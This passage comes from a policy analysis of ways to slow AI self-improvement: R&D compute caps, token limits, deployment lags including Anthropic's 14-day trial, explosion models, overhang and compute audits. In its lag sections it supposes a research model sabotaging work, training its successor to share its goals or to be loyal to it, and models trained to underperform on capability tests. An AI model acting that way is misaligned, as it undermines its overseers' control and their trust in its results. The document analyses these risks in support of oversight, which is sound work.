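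Calero thinks a hard cap suits dangers that could appear suddenly, such as an AI system escaping control, because it lets the government keep the pace of progress strictly below a chosen level. The tax is meant for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. It would start only above a threshold, so small companies would pay nothing.

Suppose the tax started at 200,000 H100-equivalents running all year and the hard cap was 500,000. The tax rate on each additional chip would rise steadily between those two points, from zero to 100% of the chip's rental cost. At $2 per chip-hour, a company at the cap would pay about $8.8 billion for its research compute and another $2.6 billion in tax. A company using 250,000 would pay about $73 million in tax. The tax would restrain research less as better software made each chip more valuable for research, whereas the hard cap would stay the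 same unless the government changed it.

Unlike a 15% share, a fixed amount does not grow when a company buys more chips for customers. It still allows progress to speed up, because better software yields more research from each FLOP. Calero would let the caps rise over time at a rate that governments could adjust, and would give companies a larger allowance if regulators approved their plans for managing faster progress.

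Calero would count any compute or outside AI service that a company controls and whose results benefit its R&D. This covers research agents rented from a competitor, which a rule about the company's own chips would miss. A company could still try to label research as customer inference, or to split itself into several legal entities, each with its own allowance. Regulators would have to add related entities together to prevent such splitting. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks compute limits are easy to measure but seem fairly easy to game. The limit on single training runs helps because one huge run would be harder to disguise than thousands of small jobs.

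A cap on each company also restricts only the leading companies. Companies with less compute could catch up, and published research would keep spreading. Calero suggests limits on the whole field might be necessary if much of the progress came from outside the capped companies.

Governments could apply these R&D limits all the time or only after a trigger. Lifland gives a 10% cap as an example of a constant limit. IFP, a Washington think tank, prefers a trigger. It wants to identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage companies to move compute to customers or safety work once they cross a threshold.

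### A limit on copies or tokens

The most direct way to limit an AI research workforce would be to limit its size. A rule could limit how many research agents each company runs at once, or how many tokens it uses for research each day. This idea is less developed than the R&D caps, although the AI Futures Project lists the use of AI in AI research among the things a government could restrict. The strictest version would ban the use of AI in AI research.

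A limit on the number of copies would encourage companies to use more chips for each copy to make it run faster. This could make the limit much weaker, because in Forethought's model faster researchers speed up progress more than extra ones do.

A token limit avoids this problem but raises others. If one person's daily work takes an AI about 2.5 million output tokens, as estimated earlier, a company with 2,000 researchers would need 5 billion tokens a day to give each of them one AI worker. If a later model needed a third as many tokens for the same work, the same daily limit would allow 6,000 AI workers. A better model might also do more valuable work than a person. Counting input tokens as well would be a poor measure of the compute agents use, because they read far more than they write and chips can often reuse earlier calculations for most of that input.

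In theory, a regulator could limit how much research the agents can do. Tadepalli measures this in researcher-equivalents by multiplying the physical compute that runs the agents by its efficiency. A cap in that unit would automatically allow fewer chips as software improved. But the regulator would need a trusted estimate of how many researchers each model was worth, and current estimates vary by a factor of ten or more.

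Aguirre suggests that a limit of this kind could be enforced with chips that stop after a set amount of running time, FLOP or possibly tokens unless their permission is renewed. But a meter on a chip counts tokens for customers and researchers alike, so the regulator would also need to know what the tokens were for.

### A limit on all AI use

Governments could avoid that question by limiting inference for every purpose. Calero rejects a flat tax on tokens as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, because that risk comes mostly from more capable models and the tax falls on widespread use of existing ones. The tax would slow progress only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for research.

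A tax on tokens might shift compute towards research. If the government taxed only the tokens that companies sell, customers would buy fewer, and companies could give the spare chips to their own agents. Taxing internal use as well would close that loophole but might have little effect. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of inference a day in the autumn, so a 10% tax at list prices would add $240 a day to the cost of employing someone who is probably already very expensive. Calero supports a tax on AI use for a different purpose, to slow job losses. That tax would rise with the model's capability, although companies could avoid a high rate by running open-weight models themselves.

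A moratorium on new data centres would limit training and experiments as well as inference. Calero objects that it would limit all three equally, holding back ordinary uses of less capable AI, which give institutions a chance to adapt, and scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. IFP makes a similar objection to some politicians' proposed bans on data centres. A moratorium also wouldn't restrict existing chips, so a company short of compute could continue its research by serving fewer customers.

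### How much it matters to cover experiments

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to prefer limits that cover experiments. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half. The calculation uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

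With this formula, cutting both labour and experiment compute to a quarter reduces the speed of progress to 25% of its previous level. Cutting only labour to a quarter reduces it to 47%. If agents had been using half of the R&D compute and the company gave the freed chips to experiments, the speed would recover to about 60%. Research inference probably uses a much smaller share than that today, so a company would gain little from moving the chips now. It would gain more as agents used more of its compute, which is when a government would be most likely to want a cap.

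| Design | What it measures | Who is bound | What stays free | Are experiments covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s | The speed of all linked computation behind an AI system's outputs | Whoever hosts large AI systems | Any number of separate systems | Only those that agents run without significant human input |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | Share of a company's GPU-hours | AI companies, voluntarily at first | Growth in total compute, customer inference, safety research | Yes |
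| Floors of 70% for customers and 25% for safety | Shares of a company's compute | American frontier AI companies | About 5% for capabilities, growth in total compute | Yes |
| Hard cap with a tax below it | FLOP spent on R&D in a year | Large AI companies, together with related entities | R&D below the tax threshold, customer inference | Yes |
| Limit on copies or tokens | Research agents running at once, or tokens they use | Companies that use agents for AI research | Experiments run by people, better or more efficient models | No |
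| Flat token tax | Tokens sold, and possibly tokens used internally | Companies that run AI models | Experiments and training | No |
| Data-centre moratorium | New computing capacity | Companies that build data centres | Any use of existing chips | Yes, along with every other use |

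## Is it better to limit which models may do research?

The main alternative to a compute cap is to keep a company's newest models out of AI research for a time, without limiting the amount of research inference. This would probably be a useful addition to a cap, but on its own it would gain much less time than a cap unless the delay lasted many months. Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it would try a 14-day delay.

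### Lags and freezes

A waiting period, or deployment lag, lets a model do AI research only after a set time has passed since its training. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research, however old the model is. Under a nine-month lag, a model that finished training in January could start helping to build its successors in October. Under a freeze at that model's level, a more capable model that finished in March could never help unless the regulator raised the level.

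In August, the AI Futures Project's best guess at a suitable lag was nine months. The group thought one country could adopt a freeze on its own only if the level was fairly high, presumably because developers elsewhere would otherwise overtake its own. A freeze also needs a trusted measure of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a lag needs only a date. A company could train its models to do badly on the test, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models on research tasks, to bring out what they can do, and by searching the company's research records.

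A lag can also be defined by capability. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean allow for a version in which a company may use any model no more capable than the ones it trained a set number of months ago. A company could then build a small model that matches last year's large one but takes less compute to run, and run many more copies of it. A strict age limit would delay the small model too. Neither version limits the number of copies, so a company could make up part of the loss by giving more chips to its older models.

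According to OpenAI, its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. With a seven-month lag, OpenAI's researchers would have had roughly the March agents in October, although some of the improvement may have come from better tools or a better choice of tasks.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In his account, it ranges from work companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data and speeding up the arithmetic on their chips, to a model building its successor, which builds the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do the last of these yet but may be able to soon, and that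 any company that allowed it would be acting dangerously.

His waiting period is meant to fall between those extremes. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Companies could continue automated research in the meantime, but only with models whose waiting period had ended.

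Anthropic's own trial is much narrower. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Older models can continue that research at any scale, and the trial, as worded, does not stop the new model from doing safety research or serving customers. It does not limit experiments either. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the trial an experiment that may grow longer.

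The effect of limiting which models may do research depends heavily on what counts as a new model. A company that improved its model by 3% ten times would end up with one about a third better, yet it could argue that no single update was a significant advance. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with a fixed earlier model instead of the previous one. It is also hard to limit research by its purpose, because work that isn't aimed at capabilities can still contribute to them. For example, if the new model rewrites the software that serves customers, the company can run more research agents on the same chips.

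The trial also binds only Anthropic. If the company released a new model within the 14 days, a competitor could rent it for its own research. Lifland and Dean therefore distinguish a lag on internal use from a uniform lag, which also delays outside use. Amodei's legal version would prevent some of this outside research without delaying release, since it would restrict what anyone could use the model for.

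### How much delay a wait would cause

The AI Futures Project has used its own forecasting model to estimate the effect of these waits. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the estimated delay to two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
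|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The forecasts also depend on the group's view of how AI research works, and its members' median dates for the full automation of coding range from 2027 to 2030.

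Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Lifland's model gives a median delay of only two or three days from this postponement, though he thinks that is slightly too low. The postponement is three times as long as the 14-day wait, but it happens once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. Researchers can also keep improving their methods until pretraining starts. Still, the longer waits in the table produce much less delay than the year that Larsen and Dean roughly estimate for a 15% cap on capabilities R&D.

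A lag has more effect when progress is fast, because the permitted model is then further behind the newest one. Suppose the amount of research a company's chips can do with the best available model doubles at a steady rate. The next table shows how much of that research the company could still do if it had to use the best model from before the lag.

| Time for AI research labour to double | 14-day wait | 75-day wait | Nine-month wait |
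|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Three months | 90% | 56% | 13% |
| One month | 73% | 18% | 0.2% |

The calculation exaggerates the effect in the lower rows, because a long lag would slow the doubling. It also covers only AI labour. If research speed depends on labour to the power of 0.55, as in the Greenblatt formula that Tadepalli used, a fall to 56% of the labour would slow research to about 73% of its former speed.

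The AI Futures Project sees a political advantage in this pattern. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect a lag to have very little downside, so they have less reason to oppose one.

### Is 14 days too short?

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the trial is hopelessly inadequate. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If each 14-day wait halted all progress, the company would gain 84 days. He thinks six may well be an overestimate, in which case the gain would be smaller.

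The assumption that progress halts is also generous, as Häggström acknowledges. Older models would keep running experiments during the wait, and the company could save up ideas for the new model to work through on the fifteenth day. This is probably why Lifland's estimate for 14-day waits (about four weeks by the later milestone) is only a third of Häggström's, although the two calculations end at different points. Some of the 14 days may also overlap with testing Anthropic would have done anyway.

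Amodei defends a short delay by saying that it still stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Competition is the obvious reason not to wait longer. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day wait that only Anthropic observed would set it back about two months by the time AI research was fully automated, which could be most of such a lead. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

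The trial came while Anthropic was under pressure from former allies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Häggström is right that a two-week wait gains almost no time. The better argument for the trial is that it gives Anthropic practice, which is partly why Lifland values it. Anthropic will have to decide which work counts as capabilities research and keep a new model out of that work while its staff use it for other things. A law with a longer wait would require every company to do the same, so it would help if Anthropic published what went wrong.

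### Caps and lags together

Lifland and Dean think compute caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and say they could easily change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two. A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, while a lag or freeze has more lasting benefits. They think the choice is close enough that if one is much easier to adopt, advocates should push for it.

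The timing differs because a lag has little effect while models contribute little to research. The AI Futures Project compared a nine-month lag with compute floors that leave about 5% for capabilities work. It expects progress under the lag to be faster than under the floors at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones. It also thinks extra time is more valuable at the higher levels, where the dangers are greater and AI systems can help more with safety research.

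A long lag would also delay the point at which a model on a company's research team could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its own goals. It would probably reverse the usual order, in which a company's staff use a new model before the public does. Under a nine-month lag, customers could have the model for months before it worked on AI research, so governments and outside researchers would have time to find out what it could do. A 14-day wait would reverse the order only if the company released the model almost as soon as it finished training.

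However, a lag does not restrict experiments. If Tadepalli is right that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, much of the speed-up would continue under a lag while the company kept adding chips for research.

### Checking that the newest model stays out

A lag seems easier to check than a cap, because the auditor mainly has to find out which model did the work. Under Amodei's version, the auditor must also decide what counts as AI research, because the new model may still do other things. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. Ideally, it would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Another option is to allow safety research only within the floor for published safety work.

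The job logs that Larsen and Dean propose for a cap would also help enforce a limit on which models may do research. Each entry for internal inference would record the model, the time and any research jobs the model launched. An auditor could then trace an experiment back to the agent that started it and check the model's age. Lifland argues that such records are necessary even for a delay on internal use, because a company could otherwise run the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

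Small errors in those records would matter more under a lag than under a cap. Larsen and Dean think that thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's compute figures to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all its compute, a company under a 15% cap could really be using up to 21% for capabilities. Under a lag, a company could hide forbidden agents within the same margin of error. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6% of its chips was about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough on the earlier estimate for agents to do the work of 300,000 people. A company would find it harder to hide those agents from its own researchers, who would notice which model they were working with, so protection for whistleblowers may matter more for a lag than precise accounting.

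### Letting risk decide the length

Evan Hubinger, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), favors blocking internal use of new models over moving compute away from capabilities research. He mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessments, in which the block would depend on the danger a model poses and would not end just because a set date had passed.

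An example from the AI Futures Project supports this approach. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself. A compute cap would slow the company's research but let the model keep working on it. The company needs to stop using that model for research until it has a remedy. Assessments could also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, which neither a cap nor a fixed lag does.

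The difficulty is that somebody has to judge the risk. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements, given the present state of risk assessment. He still agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block a dangerous model from internal use, because he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the risks for the public. The agency in Amodei's proposal could use a fixed wait as a minimum and extend it for any model that failed its assessment.

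## How much time would a cap buy?

A strict cap on all of a company's capabilities R&D compute might delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A cap on research inference alone would probably delay it by a few months at most, because the company could use the freed chips for experiments. Either delay would shrink if a government lifted the cap suddenly.

### Three cuts, worked through

This example uses the Cobb-Douglas version of the research formula, with a weight of 1/3 on labour and 2/3 on experiments. Returns are constant, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. For now, the example assumes that software does not improve and that agents supply all the labour. The company has 300,000 research chips and uses 100,000 to run agents and 200,000 to run experiments, which is the split that gives the fastest progress with these weights.

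Suppose a cap limits research inference to 10% of R&D compute, or 30,000 chips. If the other 70,000 move to experiments, labour falls to 0.3 of its old level and experiment compute rises to 1.35 times its old level. The new speed is 0.3^(1/3) × 1.35^(2/3), which is 0.67 × 1.22, or 0.82, so progress slows by 18%.

If the 70,000 chips go to customers instead, experiment compute stays the same and progress slows by 33%.

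The largest cut is in Larsen and Dean's illustration, where capabilities R&D falls from 66% of the company's compute to 20%. Agents, experiments and the speed of progress all fall to 30% of their old level.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, which is lower when labour and experiments are stronger complements.

| σ | Inference capped, freed chips go to experiments | Inference capped, freed chips leave R&D | All R&D compute cut from 66% to 20% |
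|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 6% slower | 27% slower | 70% slower |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 18% | 33% | 70% |
| 0.83 | 22% | 35% | 70% |
| 0.71 | 26% | 37% | 70% |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The last column never changes, because the cut shrinks both inputs equally, so the uncertainty about σ does not matter there.

In the example, stronger complementarity makes an inference cap more powerful only because the company starts with no agents to spare. Suppose better software had already given the company ten times as many agents on the same chips. At σ = 0.71, the cap would then slow progress by 22% if the freed chips left R&D and by 2% if they went to experiments. With perfect complements, the cap would have no effect until agents became scarce again. A company in that position would probably have moved chips to experiments already.

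The slowdowns would be smaller today for two other reasons. People still do much of the research, and if they supplied half the labour, the 33% slowdown would fall to 13%. On the earlier estimate, research inference is probably nearer 7% of OpenAI's R&D compute than 33%, so a 10% cap would not yet restrict it.

Assuming constant returns to compute may also overstate how much a cap would slow research. Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, in which case the cut from 66% to 20% slows research by 45% instead of 70%.

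### Adding feedback

So far the software has stood still. If better software speeds up the research that improves it, a small change in speed can move the date of an explosion by a lot. The simplest equation for this is:

dA/dt = g × A^(1+ε)

A is software efficiency, which starts at 1; g is its initial growth rate; and ε is the strength of the feedback. If ε is 0, software improves at a steady percentage rate. If ε is above 0, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite at time 1/(εg). The conditions Whitfill and Wu derived for an explosion are conditions for ε to be above 0.

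Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example with ε = 0.39, which they take from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues. They set g at 15.4% a month, a rate that would double software every 4.5 months if growth did not accelerate. In the example, the first three doublings take 3.9, 3.0 and 2.3 months, and the explosion comes after 16.65 months. Li and colleagues use these values as an illustration, not to forecast a date.

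Infinite progress is impossible. Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient after the full automation of AI research before it reached its limits, and a cap would not change those limits. The date is still a useful guide, because most of the gain comes very late. In the example, software is 10 times better after about 10 months, 1,000 times better after 15.5 months and a million times better just before that date.

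An R&D compute cap fixed in FLOP lowers g but does not change ε, so progress still accelerates, but from a slower start. If each cut in the worked example reduces g by the same percentage, the explosion moves from month 17 to month 20 when the freed chips go to experiments, and to month 25 when they leave R&D. When the cut applies to all R&D compute, the explosion moves to month 55.

These dates assume that the cap begins on day one. A cap stretches only the time that remains, so the 70% cut would gain 38 months if it began then, about 11 months if it began a year later, and less than 4 if it began in month 15. Waiting for a clearer idea of when the explosion will happen may not help much, because in Li and colleagues' model improvements arrive at random and uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time.

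The example also assumes that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for running agents. If it reduced only the compute needed for agents, ε would be about −0.5 with the weights used above, and there would be no explosion for a cap to delay.

### Limits fixed in copies

A limit on the number of copies weakens the feedback. Better software increases research labour partly by letting more copies run on the same chips and partly by making each copy better or faster. If a rule fixes the number of copies, better software can increase research labour only by improving each copy.

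The effect of a cap depends on how much of the growth in labour would have come from extra copies. In Chan and colleagues' formula, ε is 1.40 (the returns to labour) minus 1.01 (the rate at which ideas get harder to find). Fixing the number of copies reduces the 1.40. If extra copies account for 20% of the growth in labour, ε falls to 0.11 and the explosion moves from month 17 to about month 59, even though the company loses no agents on the day the limit starts. If they account for more than about 28%, ε falls below zero and the explosion never happens, though progress continues at a declining percentage rate.

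Forethought's speculative conversion treats a doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to two doublings in the number of copies, and a doubling of inference efficiency as equivalent to one. Extra copies would then account for about a third. On these numbers, removing that third would be just enough to prevent an explosion, though the company could use its spare chips to run the existing copies faster.

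If a regulator could impose a tighter limit, fixing the total amount of AI research labour adjusted for quality, the explosion in Tadepalli's model would stop however many tasks AI learned to do. If agents were held to three times the work of the human staff, for example, total research effort could never exceed four times what the staff would manage alone. Fixing only the number of copies would not guarantee this, since each copy could keep getting more productive.

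Li and colleagues find that any fixed waiting period before improvements feed back into research prevents infinite growth in finite time, though progress still accelerates.

### The one-year estimate

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They published the proposal quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

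Gan's model, made for a different purpose, offers a rough check. It covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when AI outperforms the top human experts, which lasts 18 months without a cap. The number of research chips doubles every six months, and by the end better AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. Halving the share of compute that goes to capabilities research delays the end by 4.1 months. If the company's number of chips stayed constant, the delay would be 7.5 months.

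The same formula gives a delay of about nine months for a cut from 66% to 15%. The delay can never exceed 13 months, however long the period lasts, because the company's chips multiply 4.4-fold in 13 months, which makes up for the cut. If chips doubled only once a year, the limit would be about 26 months.

A delay of one year is therefore plausible, but it is close to the longest a percentage cap could cause while the supply of chips is growing this fast. A cap fixed in FLOP could cause a longer delay, because the limit would not rise as new chips were added.

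Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to establish a more durable policy, such as an international agreement. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. On that view, the value of the year depends almost entirely on what governments do with it.

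### What happens when the cap ends

While a cap is in force, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. The gap between what developers could build and what the rules allow is called an overhang. When the cap ends, developers can close the gap all at once.

A cap on R&D compute is particularly vulnerable to this because it leaves the company free to buy chips for its customers. On the day the cap ends, the company could move many of those chips to research. The cap would still slow the discovery of new algorithms, which a pause on large training runs would not.

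The feedback equation shows the effect of two caps on a company whose chips quadruple every year, as OpenAI's have, and whose research speed is proportional to its research compute. ε and g are the same as before. The first cap holds research compute at 30% of its starting level for a year and then ends. The second also holds it there for a year, but then lets it double annually.

| Policy | Month of the explosion | Time from a 1.9-fold software gain to the explosion |
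|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9 | 6 months |
| One-year cap, then none | 15 | 3 months |
| One-year cap, then a limit that doubles each year | 34 | 22 months |

Software reaches the 1.9-fold gain by the end of the capped year. A year of strict limits therefore delays the explosion by less than six months and halves the time available for everything after that point. If the later stages are the dangerous ones, people would have less time to deal with them than without a cap.

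Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that the time worth having falls in a "critical window", when AI is close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to study the danger and prepare for it. A six-month pause before the window opens only delays it by six months, and the faster progress afterwards can make the window shorter. Leicht likewise calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position.

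AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that progress probably would not fully catch up after a pause, because impressive AI systems attract more researchers and a pause interrupts that process. Calero also expects an incomplete catch-up. AI Impacts also asks how much better it is to have two years' worth of progress over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once. Steady progress seems much better if the goal is for society to adapt as capabilities arrive.

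The overhang could become very large under a long agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause software progress from about 2030 while they continue to build chips. The world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also use algorithms it had banned.

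Forethought leans towards doing the opposite at first, by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. But developers may then depend on models whose reasoning is harder for people to read, whereas more compute would let them run large models that reason in plain text. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but notes that adding chips later is easier than persuading countries to destroy chips they already have.

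Calero proposes letting the limit rise slowly, at a rate regulators can adjust. This keeps progress slow inside the critical window, even if no one knows exactly when it opens. It also uses up some of the overhang, which makes the limit easier to enforce. As an overhang grows, reaching a forbidden capability costs less, so more developers can afford it and each gains more by breaking the rules. A tax on R&D compute relieves some of the pressure automatically, because it restrains companies less as software improves.

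A very long limit might shrink the overhang on its own. If capabilities grew slowly for five years, companies might buy fewer chips, and chip-makers would improve their products more slowly with fewer sales to learn from. Calero is not confident of this. AI companies are already short of compute, so demand might stay high anyway.

Slowing down also carries risks. Calero warns that the longer the world stays near a dangerous capability, the more chances people have to steal or misuse a model. Gan's model includes a risk of this kind, which grows with each month spent at a given capability level, but safety research accumulates over the same months and reduces it.

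Someone would also have to decide how quickly to raise the limit, and governments may be too slow to adjust it every month. Calero suggests publishing a schedule in advance that applies unless officials override it, or using automatic triggers that tighten the limit when progress passes a threshold. A complete pause could still be better if harm arrives suddenly and without warning at some level of capability, or if preparing for it takes so long that even slow progress would be too fast.

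## Can research inference be told apart from customer inference?

Any estimate of the time a cap would gain assumes that someone can check whether a company is keeping to it. An auditor with good access to a company's records could probably separate most research inference from customer inference, but measurements from the chips alone would not be enough.

Research inference and customer inference are physically the same. A chip can run a request from a customer's coding agent and one from the AI company's own research agent through the same weights with the same serving software, possibly in a single batch. A request counts as research inference because of who sent it and what they will do with the answer, neither of which changes the computation. The subject of the request isn't enough to tell the two apart. A university that rents a model to design a better neural network is a customer,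 while an AI company's accountant who asks the same model about an invoice is using internal inference but isn't doing AI research.

### A log of every job

The most detailed plan for recording those facts is the Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure, the reporting half of Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap capabilities R&D. A company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry would give the type of chip and the time, plus other details that depend on the type of job.

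| Type of job | Who is behind it | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| R&D, such as an experiment or training run | The employee who owns the job | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
| Customer inference | The customer's account or access key | Model, tokens, transcript if the company may keep it, and whether the text feeds into training |
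| Internal inference | An internal access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The owner of the monitoring job | Model, tokens, transcript if the company may keep it, and the jobs under watch |

The log therefore separates customer inference from internal inference by the account that sent the request. An auditor can use the links between jobs to trace an experiment back to the agent that started it. The links are less useful when an agent spends a day reading papers and then suggests an idea to a colleague, because it starts no jobs, and the auditor needs the transcript instead.

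The company then converts all its chips into one unit, and the choice of conversion rate can change the result a lot. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does research on 40,000 newer chips. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, which is roughly Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's GB200, research takes 50% of the compute. At 1.5 H100s per chip it takes 38%, and at 4 it takes 62%. No single rate is correct, because a newer chip's advantage depends on whether it is training a model or running one. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish the rates they use, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

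Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. One is customer inference, with the part that the company later trains on listed separately. Another is safeguard classifiers, the models that check traffic for misuse. Capabilities R&D and R&D with minimal effect on capabilities are separate categories. The rest is idle compute, such as spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

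Internal inference includes model tests, the company's own coding agents and the rollouts used in reinforcement learning. Larsen and Dean divide it between capabilities and safety, but their example of a published report doesn't list it separately. The report would show that capabilities R&D took 64% of the compute, but not how much of that went to research agents. The total is enough to check a cap on all capabilities R&D. A cap on research inference alone would need another line in the report, which the company could fill in from the same log.

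### Publishing and auditing the figures

Larsen and Dean suggest a public report roughly every two weeks. It would give the allocation, explain how the company and its auditor arrived at it, and list possible mistakes, including any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample, weighted by compute used, of perhaps 30 projects that the company had counted as non-capabilities work.

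If a tenth of the non-capabilities compute belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 projects would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2% was misclassified, the chance would be 45% for one report but above 99% over eight reports, or about four months. However, somebody would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the company's own description of it.

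The reports would need legal force to be of much use. Larsen and Dean would first put them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them as soon as possible to documents where false statements carry real liability, such as financial filings. They expect companies would then check themselves, because chief executives and boards would want to be very sure of the numbers.

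An outside auditor then verifies the report. Lifland divides this work into two tasks: confirming that the compute the auditor can see is used as claimed, and confirming that there is no compute the auditor can't see. The second task is mostly about finding chips, including any not listed in a register. The first depends on the labels in the log, and mislabelling is the main weakness of the whole system.

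### Cases that are hard to sort

Some inference is run only to produce training data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, notes that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the compute used to train a model. Developers now also rely heavily on synthetic data, on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and on reinforcement learning for reasoning, all of which can use a lot of compute. Larsen and Dean count data generation as capabilities work. It is one of the easier kinds of research inference to identify, because the company usually knows at the time why it is generating the data.

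Customer traffic that a company later trains on is harder to classify, because the right label isn't known when the compute is used. When a customer asks a question in March, the compute is customer inference. If the company trains on the conversation in June, the same compute belongs under capabilities, but several reports have already come out by then. Larsen and Dean apply the same rule if the company paraphrases the conversation first. The company could revise its old reports, but it would be simpler to decide in advance which accounts it will train on and label their traffic immediately. The label matters because the 2% of compute in Larsen and Dean's example would use up about an eighth of a 15% cap.

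Safety research often improves capabilities too. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research agent. Larsen and Dean's rule counts such work as capabilities R&D. They admit they can't give a crisp definition, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it cannot advance capabilities much. A strict boundary is easier to defend in an audit, but under a tight cap it discourages safety work that also improves capabilities. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, say accounting rules should reduce opportunities for gaming without discouraging companies from managing risk. Exempting approved safety projects would help, although the auditor would have to judge each exemption.

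Some customers have privacy agreements under which the AI company does not keep their data, so the log has no transcripts for them. The auditor would see only an account, a model, a time and a number of tokens. For a hospital or a bank this may be enough, because the auditor mainly needs to know that the account belongs to a real outside customer.

### How accurate could the audit be?

Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. The error of about 6% mentioned earlier assumes additional auditing measures, which they think would work even if a company had strong reasons to distort its figures. No one has yet run such an audit, so the 6% is only an estimate.

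If the 6% error refers to all of a company's compute, an auditor could check some caps but not others. A cut in capabilities R&D from 66% of compute to 20% is far larger than the error, so an auditor could confirm that a company had made most of it. Research inference is much smaller, at 3.5% of OpenAI's compute by the earlier rough estimate. An auditor could not distinguish a company using 3.5% from one using 9.5% and running nearly three times as many agents. The problem would ease as agents took more of the compute. At 28%, which is three doublings away, the same error would leave a range of 22% to 34%.

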